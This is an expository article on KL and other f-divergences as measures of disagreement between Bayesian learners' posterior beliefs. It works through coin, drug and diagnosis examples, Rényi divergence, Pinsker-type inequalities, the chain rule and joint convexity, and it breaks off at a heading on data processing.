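# KL and f-divergences between posterior beliefs: how far two learners' opinions can separate

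## Two agents learning about one unknown: the setting

A divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, which have many uses in statistics and information theory. If two people each express their opinion about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, a divergence between the two distributions measures their disagreement, so theorems about divergences are also theorems about how far two people can disagree.

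Philosophers care about such theorems because they want to know whether two reasonable people can look at the same evidence and still disagree. Statisticians want to know how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's initial assumptions. Economists care because most of their models give everyone the same starting beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, call this common prior assumption one of the cornerstones of modern economic analysis. Its usual defence is that people with enough shared experience come to agree anyway, and whether they do is a mathematical question.

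### Beliefs about a coin

The mathematics treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these degrees credences and gives the two norms that most Bayesians accept: a person's credences should obey the laws of probability, and new evidence should change them by a fixed rule. A credence describes a person's belief, so it can differ from the actual chance of an event. In an example from an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, but Mary believes it is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

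Mary is sure of the coin's bias, but she is wrong. Someone less sure would spread belief over several possible biases. The unknown parameter θ is the coin's long-run frequency of heads, and an agent's prior is the agent's probability distribution over θ before any tosses. Two agents, Ann and Bob, both think θ must be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Ann leans towards the low value and Bob towards the high one. They then see one toss land heads.

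To learn from the toss they need a likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the evidence for each value of the parameter. Here it is simple, since a coin of bias θ lands heads with probability θ. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the evidence x:

posterior(θ) = likelihood(x given θ) × prior(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all values of θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1.

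| Bias θ | Likelihood of heads | Ann's prior | Bob's prior | Ann's posterior | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 2/9 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 2/3 |

Both agents have moved towards the high value, and Bob is still ahead of Ann. The rule is easier to see in odds form. As Liang (2022) puts it in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the odds between two hypotheses after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. Ann began with odds of 1 to 2 for a bias of 3/4 against 1/4. Heads is three times as likely with a bias of 3/4 as with 1/4, so her odds become 3 to 2. The prior matters as much as the likelihood. In Liang's example of a medical test, a positive result is 19 times as likely in people who have the condition as in people who do not. If only one person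 in a hundred has it, someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it.

Ann's prior probability was twice Bob's at θ = 1/4, equal to it at 1/2 and half of it at 3/4. The toss multiplies all three ratios by 9/7. Both agents multiply their priors by the same likelihood, so it cancels when we divide Ann's posterior by Bob's, leaving the prior ratio times a constant.

The denominator p(x) is the probability the agent gave to the evidence before seeing it. It comes from the agent's predictive distribution, which averages the likelihood over the agent's beliefs about the parameter. Before the toss, Ann's predictive probability of heads was 7/16 and Bob's was 9/16. The factor 9/7 is the ratio of Bob's probability to Ann's. For the next toss, Ann's probability is 15/28, or about 0.54, and Bob's is 23/36, or about 0.64.

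θ need not be limited to three values. Statisticians often let it take any value from 0 to 1 and describe the prior by a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work roughly like counts of heads and tails that the agent has already seen. After y heads in n tosses, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + y, β + n − y) posterior. The textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in its chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, applies this to the share of recent films that pass the Bechdel test, a check on how films represent women. A film that passes counts as a head. One friend expects most films to fail and holds a Beta(5, 11) prior, with an average of 0.31. An optimist holds Beta(14, 1), with an average of 0.93. They look at 20 films, 9 of which pass, and their averages move to 0.39 and 0.66. Each new average is a weighted average of the old one and the observed rate of 0.45, and the weight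 on the old one shrinks as the number of films grows.

### Where a difference between posteriors comes from

Bayes' rule computes a posterior from a prior, a likelihood and evidence, so two agents who both follow it can reach different posteriors only if they differ in at least one of these three inputs.

The film-watchers have different priors, but they see the same sample of films and agree on how likely any sample is for a given pass rate. How freely a rational person may choose a prior is an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to. The choice affects even simple inductions. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, two people can both obey the two core norms while one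 becomes more confident that the next raven will be black and the other becomes less confident.

Agents can also differ in their likelihoods, that is, in how they interpret evidence. Suppose that Ann and Bob now agree that the coin's bias is either 1/4 or 3/4 and give each value probability 1/2. Neither sees the toss, but a witness reports heads. Ann thinks the witness always tells the truth, so her probability for the high bias rises to 0.75. Bob thinks the witness reverses the result four times in five, so his falls to 0.35. Acemoglu and colleagues think that much real disagreement arises this way. An economist who believes that subsidies do nothing for investment will tend to attribute a study showing the opposite to bad data or bad methods. Before the Iraq war, experts with access to the same information disagreed about whether the country had weapons of mass destruction. Suen (2025),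 in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, models public signals that may be biased. In this model, people who disagree about the bias can move further apart as they receive more signals, and in some cases further from the truth.

The line between these two kinds of difference depends partly on what we include in the parameter. Bob's view of the witness is itself a belief about an unknown, the witness's honesty. If we enlarge the parameter to include it, as Liang does for models of this sort, then Ann and Bob share a likelihood and differ in their priors. The distinction still matters, because evidence may lead them to agree about the coin without agreeing about the coin and the witness together.

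Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, estimated how much each kind contributes in practice. They fitted a learning model to professional forecasts for several countries, made at different times before the date being forecast. Differences in initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement 24 months ahead. As the date approached, their share fell to 30%, while the share due to different readings of public information rose from almost nothing to 70%. These figures depend on how well the model describes forecasters' thinking, but they suggest that neither source is negligible.

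Finally, two agents can have seen different things. In *Bayes Rules!* two analysts share the optimist's Beta(14, 1) prior and both find that about 46% of films pass, but one has watched 13 films and the other 99. Their posterior means are 0.71 and 0.53. Agents who disagree for this reason can reach agreement by talking. Liang sets out a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 about two agents with the same prior and different private information. If their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that if the agents announce their probabilities back and forth, the probabilities become equal in a finite number of rounds.

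Throughout, the two learners see the same evidence but may differ in their priors and likelihoods. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson asks what made two people's priors differ, suggesting causes such as their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. If the cause was something like that, the two people had the same prior at some earlier time, and their current priors are posteriors after different experiences. This argument assumes that such a time existed, which a subjective Bayesian has no reason to grant. Even if it did exist, nobody can recount a whole childhood in a form that another person could update on, so for most purposes the two people might as well have different priors.

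### A learner whose models leave out the truth

Ann and Bob gave some probability to every bias they needed to consider, including the true one if the coin was fair. Suppose the coin is fair and a third learner, Dana, allows only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, with probability 1/2 on each. Liang calls an agent correctly specified if at least one parameter value in its model gives exactly the true probabilities of what it will observe, and misspecified otherwise. Dana is misspecified because neither of her biases gives the true probability of heads, 1/2.

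A misspecified learner gives the truth probability zero, which is different from being unsure of it or thinking it unlikely. A learner who gave a fair coin one chance in a million could raise that probability as the tosses came in. Dana gives a fair coin probability zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood leaves zero. She still updates correctly. Each head multiplies her odds for 3/4 over 1/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. If 100 tosses give 52 heads, the surplus is 4, her odds are 81 to 1, and she is almost 99% sure that the coin's probability of heads is 3/4. With 48 heads she would be just as sure that it is 1/4, and over a longer run her confidence swings between the two without settling.

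Before the first toss, though, Dana's predictive probability of heads was right, since the average of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2. Good predictions therefore do not show that a learner has found the true model. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) makes this point for an updating rule that departs from Bayes' rule. If some mixture (a weighted average) of the learner's models equals the true process, the learner's predictions under that rule converge to the truth, but the learner cannot identify the true process, which is not among the models.

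Two agents can be misspecified in different ways, or only one of them can be misspecified. Economists have begun to study populations of this kind. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), for instance, describes two groups of agents who play the same game, each group keeping to its own model of how actions lead to results.

### One number for a whole disagreement

The simplest way to compare two agents is by the difference between their averages, but this can be zero even when they disagree completely. Ann expects a bias of 7/16 and Bob 9/16, so their averages differ by 1/8. Carl gives probability 1 to the coin being fair and Dana gives it 0, yet both have an average of 1/2 and give heads on the next toss probability 1/2. Their predictions first differ two tosses ahead, where Carl's probability of two heads is 1/4 and Dana's is 5/16.

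Comparing the agents' probabilities for a single event is no safer. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party. The experts give the first party probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12. After they learn who won the primaries, these become 1/3 and 2/3, so the experts have moved apart on which party will win. But the largest gap between their probabilities for any event concerning the four candidates is 1/3 both before and after the news. This largest gap is the total variation between the two distributions, and it ranges from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for a case like Carl and Dana's. Nielsen and Stewart point to climate science as a field where it makes sense to compare whole distributions, since a consensus on policy may need agreement on many connected questions.

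If the total variation distance between two agents' beliefs is 0.05, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.05, and their values for any bet paying between zero and one dollar differ by at most five cents. Other divergences give other guarantees, and some increase far more than total variation when one agent thinks an event is nearly impossible and the other thinks it is merely unlikely.

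How far apart two agents are depends on which distributions we compare. The total variation between Carl's and Dana's beliefs is 1 for the bias of the coin and 0 for the next toss. Which matters depends on what the agents want to know. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that in the dispute over Iraq, the important thing was whether the weapons existed, not how often there would be news of them.

One can then ask how large the divergence between the two agents' posteriors can be, given their priors, how their models differ and what data they have seen. Total variation cannot exceed 1, but KL divergence has no upper bound and is infinite for some pairs of agents.

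Shared evidence can increase or decrease the total variation between two agents' beliefs. Nielsen and Stewart reject what they call the optimistic thesis about learning, that "Rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve disagreements." In a variant of the election example, the total variation grows from 7/24 to 1/3, although both experts update by Bayes' rule. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) uses the term "diverging attitudes" for cases where the distance between posteriors is greater than the distance between priors. For Ann and Bob, however, who watched the toss themselves, the total variation between their beliefs about the coin fell from 1/4 before it landed heads to 5/21, or about 0.24, afterwards.

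## KL divergence, f-divergences and Rényi divergence

Total variation and KL divergence look unrelated, but one recipe produces both. Take two distributions P and Q over the same parameter. At each value θ, compute the ratio t = P(θ)/Q(θ), which equals 1 where the two agree. Apply a function f to the ratio and average the results, using Q's probabilities as weights:

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(θ) × f(P(θ)/Q(θ))

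The result is an f-divergence if f(1) = 0 and f is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The function f is called the generator of the divergence. For a continuous parameter, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

Since f is convex, the divergence is never negative. The average of P(θ)/Q(θ) under Q is 1, because Q(θ) × P(θ)/Q(θ) = P(θ) and P's probabilities add up to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f is at least f of the average, so D_f is at least f(1), which is 0. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is 0 only when P and Q are identical.

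Alfréd Rényi described f-divergences in 1961. Imre Csiszár and T. Morimoto studied them independently in 1963, as did S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey in 1966. Later sources differ in whom they credit. Österreicher and Vajda cite Csiszár together with Ali and Silvey, as do Sason and Verdú (2015) in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, while Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) names only Csiszár.

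| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Formula, with p = P(θ) and q = Q(θ) | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | Σ p log(p/q) | infinite |
| Reverse KL | −log t | Σ q log(q/p) | infinite |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | half the sum of the absolute values of p − q | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | (√t − 1)² | Σ (√p − √q)² | 2 |
| Chi-squared, χ² | (t − 1)² | Σ (p − q)²/q | infinite |
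| Jensen-Shannon | t log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | KL of P from M plus KL of Q from M, where M is the average of P and Q | 2 log 2, about 1.39 |

Some authors halve the squared Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and Sason and Verdú define total variation on a scale from 0 to 2. Different generators can give the same divergence, because the average of t − 1 under Q is zero and so adding a multiple of t − 1 to f has no effect. Swapping P and Q turns the generator f(t) into t × f(1/t), so t log t becomes −log t. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon stay the same after the swap.

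### KL divergence as an expected loss

Suppose that agent A gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that a new drug works, and agent B gives it 1%. One way to judge them afterwards is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to what turned out to be true. The score is zero for an agent who was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

If the drug works, A scores log 0.1 and B scores log 0.01, so A wins by log 10, about 2.303. If it does not work, B wins by log(0.99/0.9), about 0.095. A thinks there is one chance in ten of the big win, and so expects to beat B by

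D(A||B) = 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144

B does the same sum with B's own probabilities and expects to beat A by

D(B||A) = 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.071

D(A||B) is how much lower A expects B's log score to be than its own. KL divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so each agent expects to outscore the other. D(A||B) and D(B||A) differ because A and B weight the same two outcomes by different probabilities. A's expectation comes mostly from the case where the drug works, which A thinks is ten times as likely as B does. The asymmetry shrinks as the agents' probabilities get closer. For probabilities of 10% and 9%, the two divergences are 0.00059 and 0.00057.

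The asymmetry becomes extreme when one agent is nearly certain. If A stays at 10% while B's probability falls, D(A||B) rises by about 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, for each factor of ten, without limit. It is about 1.06 when B is at one in a million and infinite when B is at zero, because A then thinks there is a 10% chance that B's score will be minus infinity. D(B||A) hardly moves, and ends at log(1/0.9), about 0.105. B is then sure that the drug does not work, and A gave that outcome 90%, so B expects A's score to be only slightly worse than its own.

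P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. D(P||Q) is infinite whenever this condition fails. Carl was certain that the coin was fair and Dana ruled that out, so the KL divergence between their beliefs is infinite in both directions.

Even with absolute continuity, KL divergence can be infinite if the parameter has infinitely many values. Suppose the parameter is a positive whole number n, P(n) is proportional to 1/n², and Q(n) halves at each step. The log of the ratio P/Q grows roughly in proportion to n, and the average of n under P is infinite, so D(P||Q) is infinite too. A learner who believes P expects occasional very large values of n, to which Q gives far less probability. D(Q||P) is only about 0.13.

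### Rényi divergence

Rényi wanted measures of uncertainty that add up over independent experiments, and found that Shannon's entropy, the standard one, is only one of many. The corresponding family of divergences has an order α, which can be any positive number except 1:

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(θ)^α Q(θ)^(1 − α)

The sum inside the logarithm comes from an f-divergence. The generator (t^α − 1)/(α − 1) gives what van Erven and Harremoës (2010), in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization*, call the power divergence, d_α, and

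D_α = log(1 + (α − 1) d_α)/(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence D_α is a strictly increasing function of the power divergence d_α, so the two rank pairs of distributions in the same order. At order 2, d_2 = χ² and D_2 = log(1 + χ²).

Rényi divergence is not an f-divergence, because it takes the logarithm after averaging. Suppose a fair coin decides whether A and B judge the drug or a question on which they agree exactly, and we compare their joint beliefs about the toss and the answer. Any f-divergence between these joint beliefs is the average of its values for the two questions, so it is half its value for the drug. For example, χ² is 0.818 for the drug and 0.409 for the joint beliefs. D_2 for the joint beliefs is log 1.409, or 0.343, which is more than half its value for the drug, 0.299.

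*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order α rises. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence. At order 1/2, the only order at which it is symmetric, it equals −2 log(1 − H²/2), where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. At order infinity, it is the log of the largest ratio P(θ)/Q(θ). This is the most by which Q's log score could fall short of P's, whichever θ is true, so the literature on statistical coding calls it the worst-case regret.

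When a learner conditions on an event, the Rényi divergence of the new distribution from the old one is −log of the event's old probability, at every order. For an event with a probability of 1/4, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39.

*Economics of disagreement* (Soklakov, 2018) interprets Rényi divergence as the expected performance of bets between people who disagree, which explains what the order does. Suppose B sells tickets at prices equal to B's own probabilities: 1 cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if the drug works, and 99 cents for one that pays a dollar if it does not. A, who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, puts 10% of the money on the drug working and 90% against it. The money grows tenfold if the drug works and falls to 0.909 of its starting value if not. The expected log growth is D(A||B) again, 0.144, which is worth as much to A as a certain return of about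 15%.

A bolder gambler would value the opportunity more. Economists measure risk aversion by the coefficient of relative risk aversion R, which is 1 for someone who maximises expected log wealth. For other values of R, the logarithm of the certain gross return that A would accept in place of the best bet is D_α(A||B), where α = 1/R. If R is 1/2, the order is 2 and A would accept a certain profit of about 82%. Someone indifferent to risk (R = 0) would put everything on the drug at 1 cent a ticket and expect ten dollars for every dollar staked, and log 10 is the divergence of order infinity. An extremely cautious A would hardly bet at all, and for this pair the divergence falls to zero as the order does.

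### The 10% and 1% beliefs on every measure

| Measure | A relative to B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| Total variation | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Chi-squared | 0.818 | 0.090 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.598 | 0.086 |
| Rényi, order infinity | 2.303 | 0.095 |

Reverse KL needs no row of its own, since it is KL with the agents swapped.

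With a single yes-or-no hypothesis, total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities A and B assign to any event) is 10% minus 1%, or 0.09. It also measures how easily an outsider could tell the two opinions apart. Suppose a referee secretly picks A's or B's distribution, draws an answer from it, and asks someone to guess whose it was. The best rule is to guess A if the answer is "works" and B otherwise. This rule is wrong with probability 0.9 when the answer came from A and 0.01 when it came from B, and the two error probabilities add up to 0.91, or 1 minus the total variation.

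Much psychological research treats disagreement as the gap between two people's probabilities. *Disagreement judgements capture more than differences in beliefs* tested that assumption on the judgements of 238 people and found that those judgements reflect more than the gap.

The square root of the chi-squared divergence is the largest gap between the two agents' expectations of any quantity, measured in standard deviations of that quantity under one agent's beliefs. For the drug, B's standard deviation is about 0.0995, so a gap of 0.09 is about 0.90 of B's standard deviation. A is less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the same gap is only 0.3 of A's standard deviation.

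The Jensen-Shannon divergence can be interpreted as the log score that A and B expect to lose by compromising. If they settle on the average of their probabilities, 5.5%, A expects to lose 0.016 and B expects to lose 0.029, for a total of 0.045. Squared Hellinger distance has no such simple interpretation for one question, but it is useful for many independent questions, as the chain rule below shows.

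The last measure is the log-ratio range, also called Hilbert's projective distance. It is the largest value of log(P/Q) over all parameter values minus the smallest. For the drug it is log 10 − log(0.9/0.99) = log 11, or about 2.398. This equals both the sum of the two divergences of order infinity and the log of the ratio between the agents' odds, which are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. Shared evidence does not change this range because it multiplies every P/Q by the same constant, as the toss did for Ann and Bob.

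### Inequalities between the measures

Someone who knows only one of these numbers can still say something about the others. Most useful is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(D(P||Q)/2)

If the KL divergence between two agents' beliefs is 0.005, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.05. For the drug, the KL divergence of 0.144 gives a bound of 0.27, and the KL divergence in the other direction gives a bound of 0.19. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller.

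Polyanskiy and Wu give a short proof of Pinsker's inequality. The two agents assign probabilities p and q to any given event. By the data-processing inequality, reducing a distribution to whether one event happens cannot increase KL divergence, so D(P||Q) is at least the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities p and q. This divergence equals the integral of (p − t)/(t(1 − t)) as t goes from q to p. Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². Choosing the event with the largest gap between p and q gives the inequality.

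Csiszár and Kullback proved the sharp version of Pinsker's inequality, and Johannes Kemperman did so independently a little later. According to Sason and Verdú, this version does not appear in the work by Pinsker that people usually cite, though combining two of his bounds gives one about 200 times weaker.

| Inequality | Values for A relative to B |
|---|---|
| TV ≤ √(D/2) | 0.09 ≤ 0.27 |
| TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)) | 0.09 ≤ 0.37 |
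| H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H √(1 − H²/4) | 0.02 ≤ 0.09 ≤ 0.22 |
| TV ≤ √χ²/2 | 0.09 ≤ 0.45 |
| H² ≤ D_1/2 ≤ D ≤ D_2 ≤ χ² | 0.049 ≤ 0.050 ≤ 0.144 ≤ 0.598 ≤ 0.818 |

The inequality with the exponential is weaker than Pinsker's when the agents' opinions are close but stronger when they are far apart. Once D reaches 2, Pinsker's bound is 1 or more and gives no information, whereas √(1 − e^(−D)) stays below 1 for every finite D. Two opinions with finite KL divergence therefore always overlap to some extent.

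The last row of the table orders Hellinger, KL and chi-squared. Van Erven and Harremoës derive it from the fact that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. This orders the three middle terms, and the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 adds H² and χ² at the ends. An upper bound on χ² therefore bounds every other term in the row, as well as total variation, which is at most √χ²/2. *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence* (2025) lists these relations as well known and singles out total variation as a lower bound on the other f-divergences. One reason is Csiszár's theorem that if f is strictly convex and D_f goes to zero, total variation also goes to zero.

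Without further assumptions, a small total variation doesn't imply a small KL divergence, and a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small χ². Suppose A gives an event a probability of 1% and B gives it e^(−10,000). Their total variation is about 0.01, but D(A||B) is about 100. If B instead gives the event a probability of one in a million, D(A||B) is about 0.08 and χ² is about 100.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a reverse bound for a finite parameter, which limits KL divergence in terms of total variation. If B's probability for every value is at least η > 0, then D(A||B) is at most (2/η) × TV². For the drug, η is 0.01 and the bound is 1.62, more than ten times the actual value. Though loose, the bound shows that small differences in probability can produce a large KL divergence only when B gives some value a probability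 close to zero.

### The chain rule

Agents rarely have opinions about only one thing. Let θ be the parameter and x some other unknown, such as data not yet seen. P's joint probability for the two is P(θ) × P(x given θ), and Q's has the same form. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns the product into a sum:

log [P(θ, x)/Q(θ, x)] = log [P(θ)/Q(θ)] + log [P(x given θ)/Q(x given θ)]

Averaging both sides under P gives the chain rule:

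D(joint) = D(P(θ)||Q(θ)) + average over θ, under P, of D(P(x given θ)||Q(x given θ))

The KL divergence between two opinions P and Q about a pair of unknowns is their divergence about the first unknown plus their average divergence about the second once the first is known. The average uses P's probabilities, so disagreements in situations that are unlikely under P get little weight.

Suppose that A and B also disagree about whether regulators will approve the drug. If the drug works, A gives approval a probability of 50% and B gives it 20%. If it does not work, both give 5%. The divergence of A's 50% from B's 20% is 0.223, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug works. The joint divergence is therefore 0.144 + 0.1 × 0.223, or 0.167. B thinks the chance is 1%, so the divergence from B to A would give this disagreement a weight of 0.01.

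One can also split the joint divergence by taking x first and θ second. Both splits add up to the same total, and the second includes the divergence between the agents' beliefs about θ after seeing x. Equating the two sums therefore relates the agents' current beliefs to their later ones.

If θ and x are independent for both agents, then by the chain rule the KL divergence between their joint beliefs is the sum of the divergences for θ and for x. If the first agent gives each of two unrelated hypotheses a probability of 10% and the second gives each 1%, the KL divergence of the first agent's beliefs from the second's is 0.289 nats. For a hundred such hypotheses it is 14.4 nats.

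Other f-divergences do not add like this. With independent unknowns, 1 + χ² multiplies, so χ² is 2.31 for two such hypotheses (more than twice 0.818) and nearly 10^26 for a hundred. For squared Hellinger distance, 1 − H²/2 multiplies, which gives a way to bound total variation when there are many unknowns and calculating it directly is awkward. For a hundred hypotheses, 1 − H²/2 falls to 0.084, so H² is 1.83 and total variation is at least 0.91. A and B therefore disagree almost completely about the whole list, although they are only nine points apart on each hypothesis.

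Total variation can stay the same as observations are added. Suppose one person is certain that a coin's bias is 1/4 and another is certain that it is 3/4. The total variation between their predictions is 1/2 for one toss and still 1/2 for two, because they disagree only about the probabilities of two heads and two tails, while their KL divergence doubles from 0.55 to 1.10. Polyanskiy and Wu point to this lack of growth in total variation as the main reason for herding in economics, where people ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them.

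The chain rule for KL divergence depends on the logarithm, which turns a product of ratios into a sum, so it does not hold for f-divergences in general. One special case does hold for every f-divergence. If two agents with beliefs P and Q share a likelihood, they give x the same probabilities for each θ. These probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the divergence between their joint beliefs about θ and x equals the divergence between their beliefs about θ alone.

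Rényi divergences come closer to the full chain rule. They add up over independent unknowns at every order α, but in general their chain rule averages under a distribution proportional to P^α × Q^(1−α) instead of P. This distribution is a blend of the two agents' opinions that neither holds, so the average is no longer either agent's expectation. KL is the case α = 1, where the blend is P.

### Distances that use the geometry of the parameter

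An f-divergence depends only on the ratios P(θ)/Q(θ) and the weights on them, not on which values of θ lie near each other. If three people are each certain of a coin's bias, at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90, then the total variation between any two of their beliefs is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, even though most of us would say that the first two people nearly agree.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does take into account how close the possible biases are to each other. If each distribution is a pile of probability along the line of possible biases, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the probability moved times how far it moves. The person at 0.50 is 0.01 from one of the other two people and 0.40 from the other. Polyanskiy and Wu point out that total variation is a Wasserstein distance for a parameter whose different values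 are all equally far apart.

A simpler alternative is the difference between the agents' means. It equals the total variation between their predictions for the next toss, so it is a sensible measure if only that toss matters. Carl and Dana have the same mean, so their difference is zero, but their Wasserstein distance is 1/4 because each half of Dana's belief lies 1/4 away from Carl's.

The difference in means and the Wasserstein distance both depend on the scale of the parameter. Suppose everyone describes the coin by its odds of heads instead, so that biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 become 1/3, 1 and 3. Carl and Dana had the same mean, but now Carl's is 1 and Dana's is 5/3, although neither has changed their mind. Their Wasserstein distance rises from 1/4 to 4/3. Any f-divergence stays the same, because relabelling the values doesn't change the probability ratios. Dependence on scale may be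 welcome for a parameter with a natural scale, such as a price or a temperature. It is harder to justify for a list of rival theories, where there may be no agreed distance between them.

Tserenjigmid (2025) studies learners who respond to information by moving to the closest distribution compatible with it, and characterises f-divergences as the class of distances for which this agrees with Bayesian updating. Suppose Ann's prior gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to the biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and she learns that the bias is not 3/4. To stay as close as possible to her prior in KL divergence, she should raise the two remaining probabilities by the same factor, because f is convex and unequal ratios therefore give a larger divergence than equal ones. This gives 2/3 and 1/3, as Bayes' rule does. To stay as close as possible in Wasserstein distance, she should move the probability on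 3/4 to its nearest neighbour, 1/2. Each remaining bias then has probability 1/2, although what she learned favours neither over the other.

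## What mixing beliefs does to the distance between them

People often build one opinion out of several. A doctor who does not know whether a patient has been abroad may hold one opinion for travellers and another for people who stayed at home. The doctor's opinion about this patient is a mixture of the two, weighted by the probability of each case. Committees that average their members' forecasts also produce mixtures.

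Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Sam, want to know whether an infection is bacterial or viral. If the patient has been abroad, Ruth gives bacteria a probability of 0.9 and Sam gives 0.6. If the patient stayed at home, Ruth gives 0.2 and Sam gives 0.5. The KL divergence of Ruth's opinion from Sam's is 0.226 for a traveller and 0.193 for someone who stayed at home. Neither doctor knows whether this patient has been abroad, and both give it a probability of 0.5. Ruth's overall probability of bacteria is then the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and Sam's is the average of 0.6 and 0.5. Both averages are 0.55, so the divergence between their overall opinions is zero, even though they would disagree if they learned the patient's travel history.

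### Joint convexity

The opposite cannot happen. If two people mix their opinions with the same weights, the divergence between the mixtures is never larger than the weighted average of the divergences they started with:

D_f((1 − λ)P₀ + λP₁ || (1 − λ)Q₀ + λQ₁) ≤ (1 − λ) D_f(P₀||Q₀) + λ D_f(P₁||Q₁)

This property is called joint convexity, and every f-divergence has it. For Ruth and Sam, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.210.

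The proof looks at one value of θ at a time. Each value contributes q × f(p/q) to the divergence, where p and q are its probabilities under P and Q. Hiai, Mosonyi and Tomamichel (2026), in *Hockey stick f-divergences*, state as a well-known lemma that this expression is convex in the pair (p, q) exactly when f is convex. To see why, let p and q be the mixed probabilities, so that p = (1 − λ)p₀ + λp₁ and q = (1 − λ)q₀ + λq₁. Then

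p/q = [(1 − λ)q₀/q] × (p₀/q₀) + [λq₁/q] × (p₁/q₁)

The two square brackets add up to 1, so the mixed ratio is a weighted average of the original ratios. Since f is convex, f(p/q) is at most the same weighted average of f(p₀/q₀) and f(p₁/q₁). Multiplying through by q gives

q f(p/q) ≤ (1 − λ) q₀ f(p₀/q₀) + λ q₁ f(p₁/q₁)

and adding this up over all values of θ gives joint convexity. In the doctors' case, Ruth's probability of bacteria is 1.5 times Sam's for a traveller and 0.4 times Sam's otherwise. The weights in the square brackets are 6/11 and 5/11, and the average ratio is exactly 1. The same happens for viruses, with ratios of 0.25 and 1.6 and weights of 4/9 and 5/9. Since f(1) = 0, nothing remains of the divergence.

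The argument works for any number of components, and *Strongly Convex Divergences* (Melbourne, 2020) extends it to a continuous family. For KL divergence, van Erven and Harremoës show that the two sides of the inequality are equal only if p₀q₁ = p₁q₀ at every value of θ. This condition holds if the ratio P/Q is the same in both components, or if the components have no value of θ in common.

When several opinions P₁, P₂ and so on face a single Q, KL divergence satisfies an exact equation. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, call it the compensation equality:

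Σ wᵢ D(Pᵢ||Q) = Σ wᵢ D(Pᵢ||M) + D(M||Q), where M = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ

In the earlier drug example, A thinks the drug has a 10% chance of working and B thinks it has a 1% chance. Suppose an enthusiast gives it 90%. The divergence from B is 0.144 for A and 3.821 for the enthusiast, an average of 1.982. If A and the enthusiast settle on 50%, their divergence from B is 1.614, which is 0.368 below that average. This difference is the average divergence of their two original opinions from the 50% mixture. In general, a group's mixture is closer to an outsider than its members are on average, by exactly the members' average divergence from the mixture.

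### Data processing

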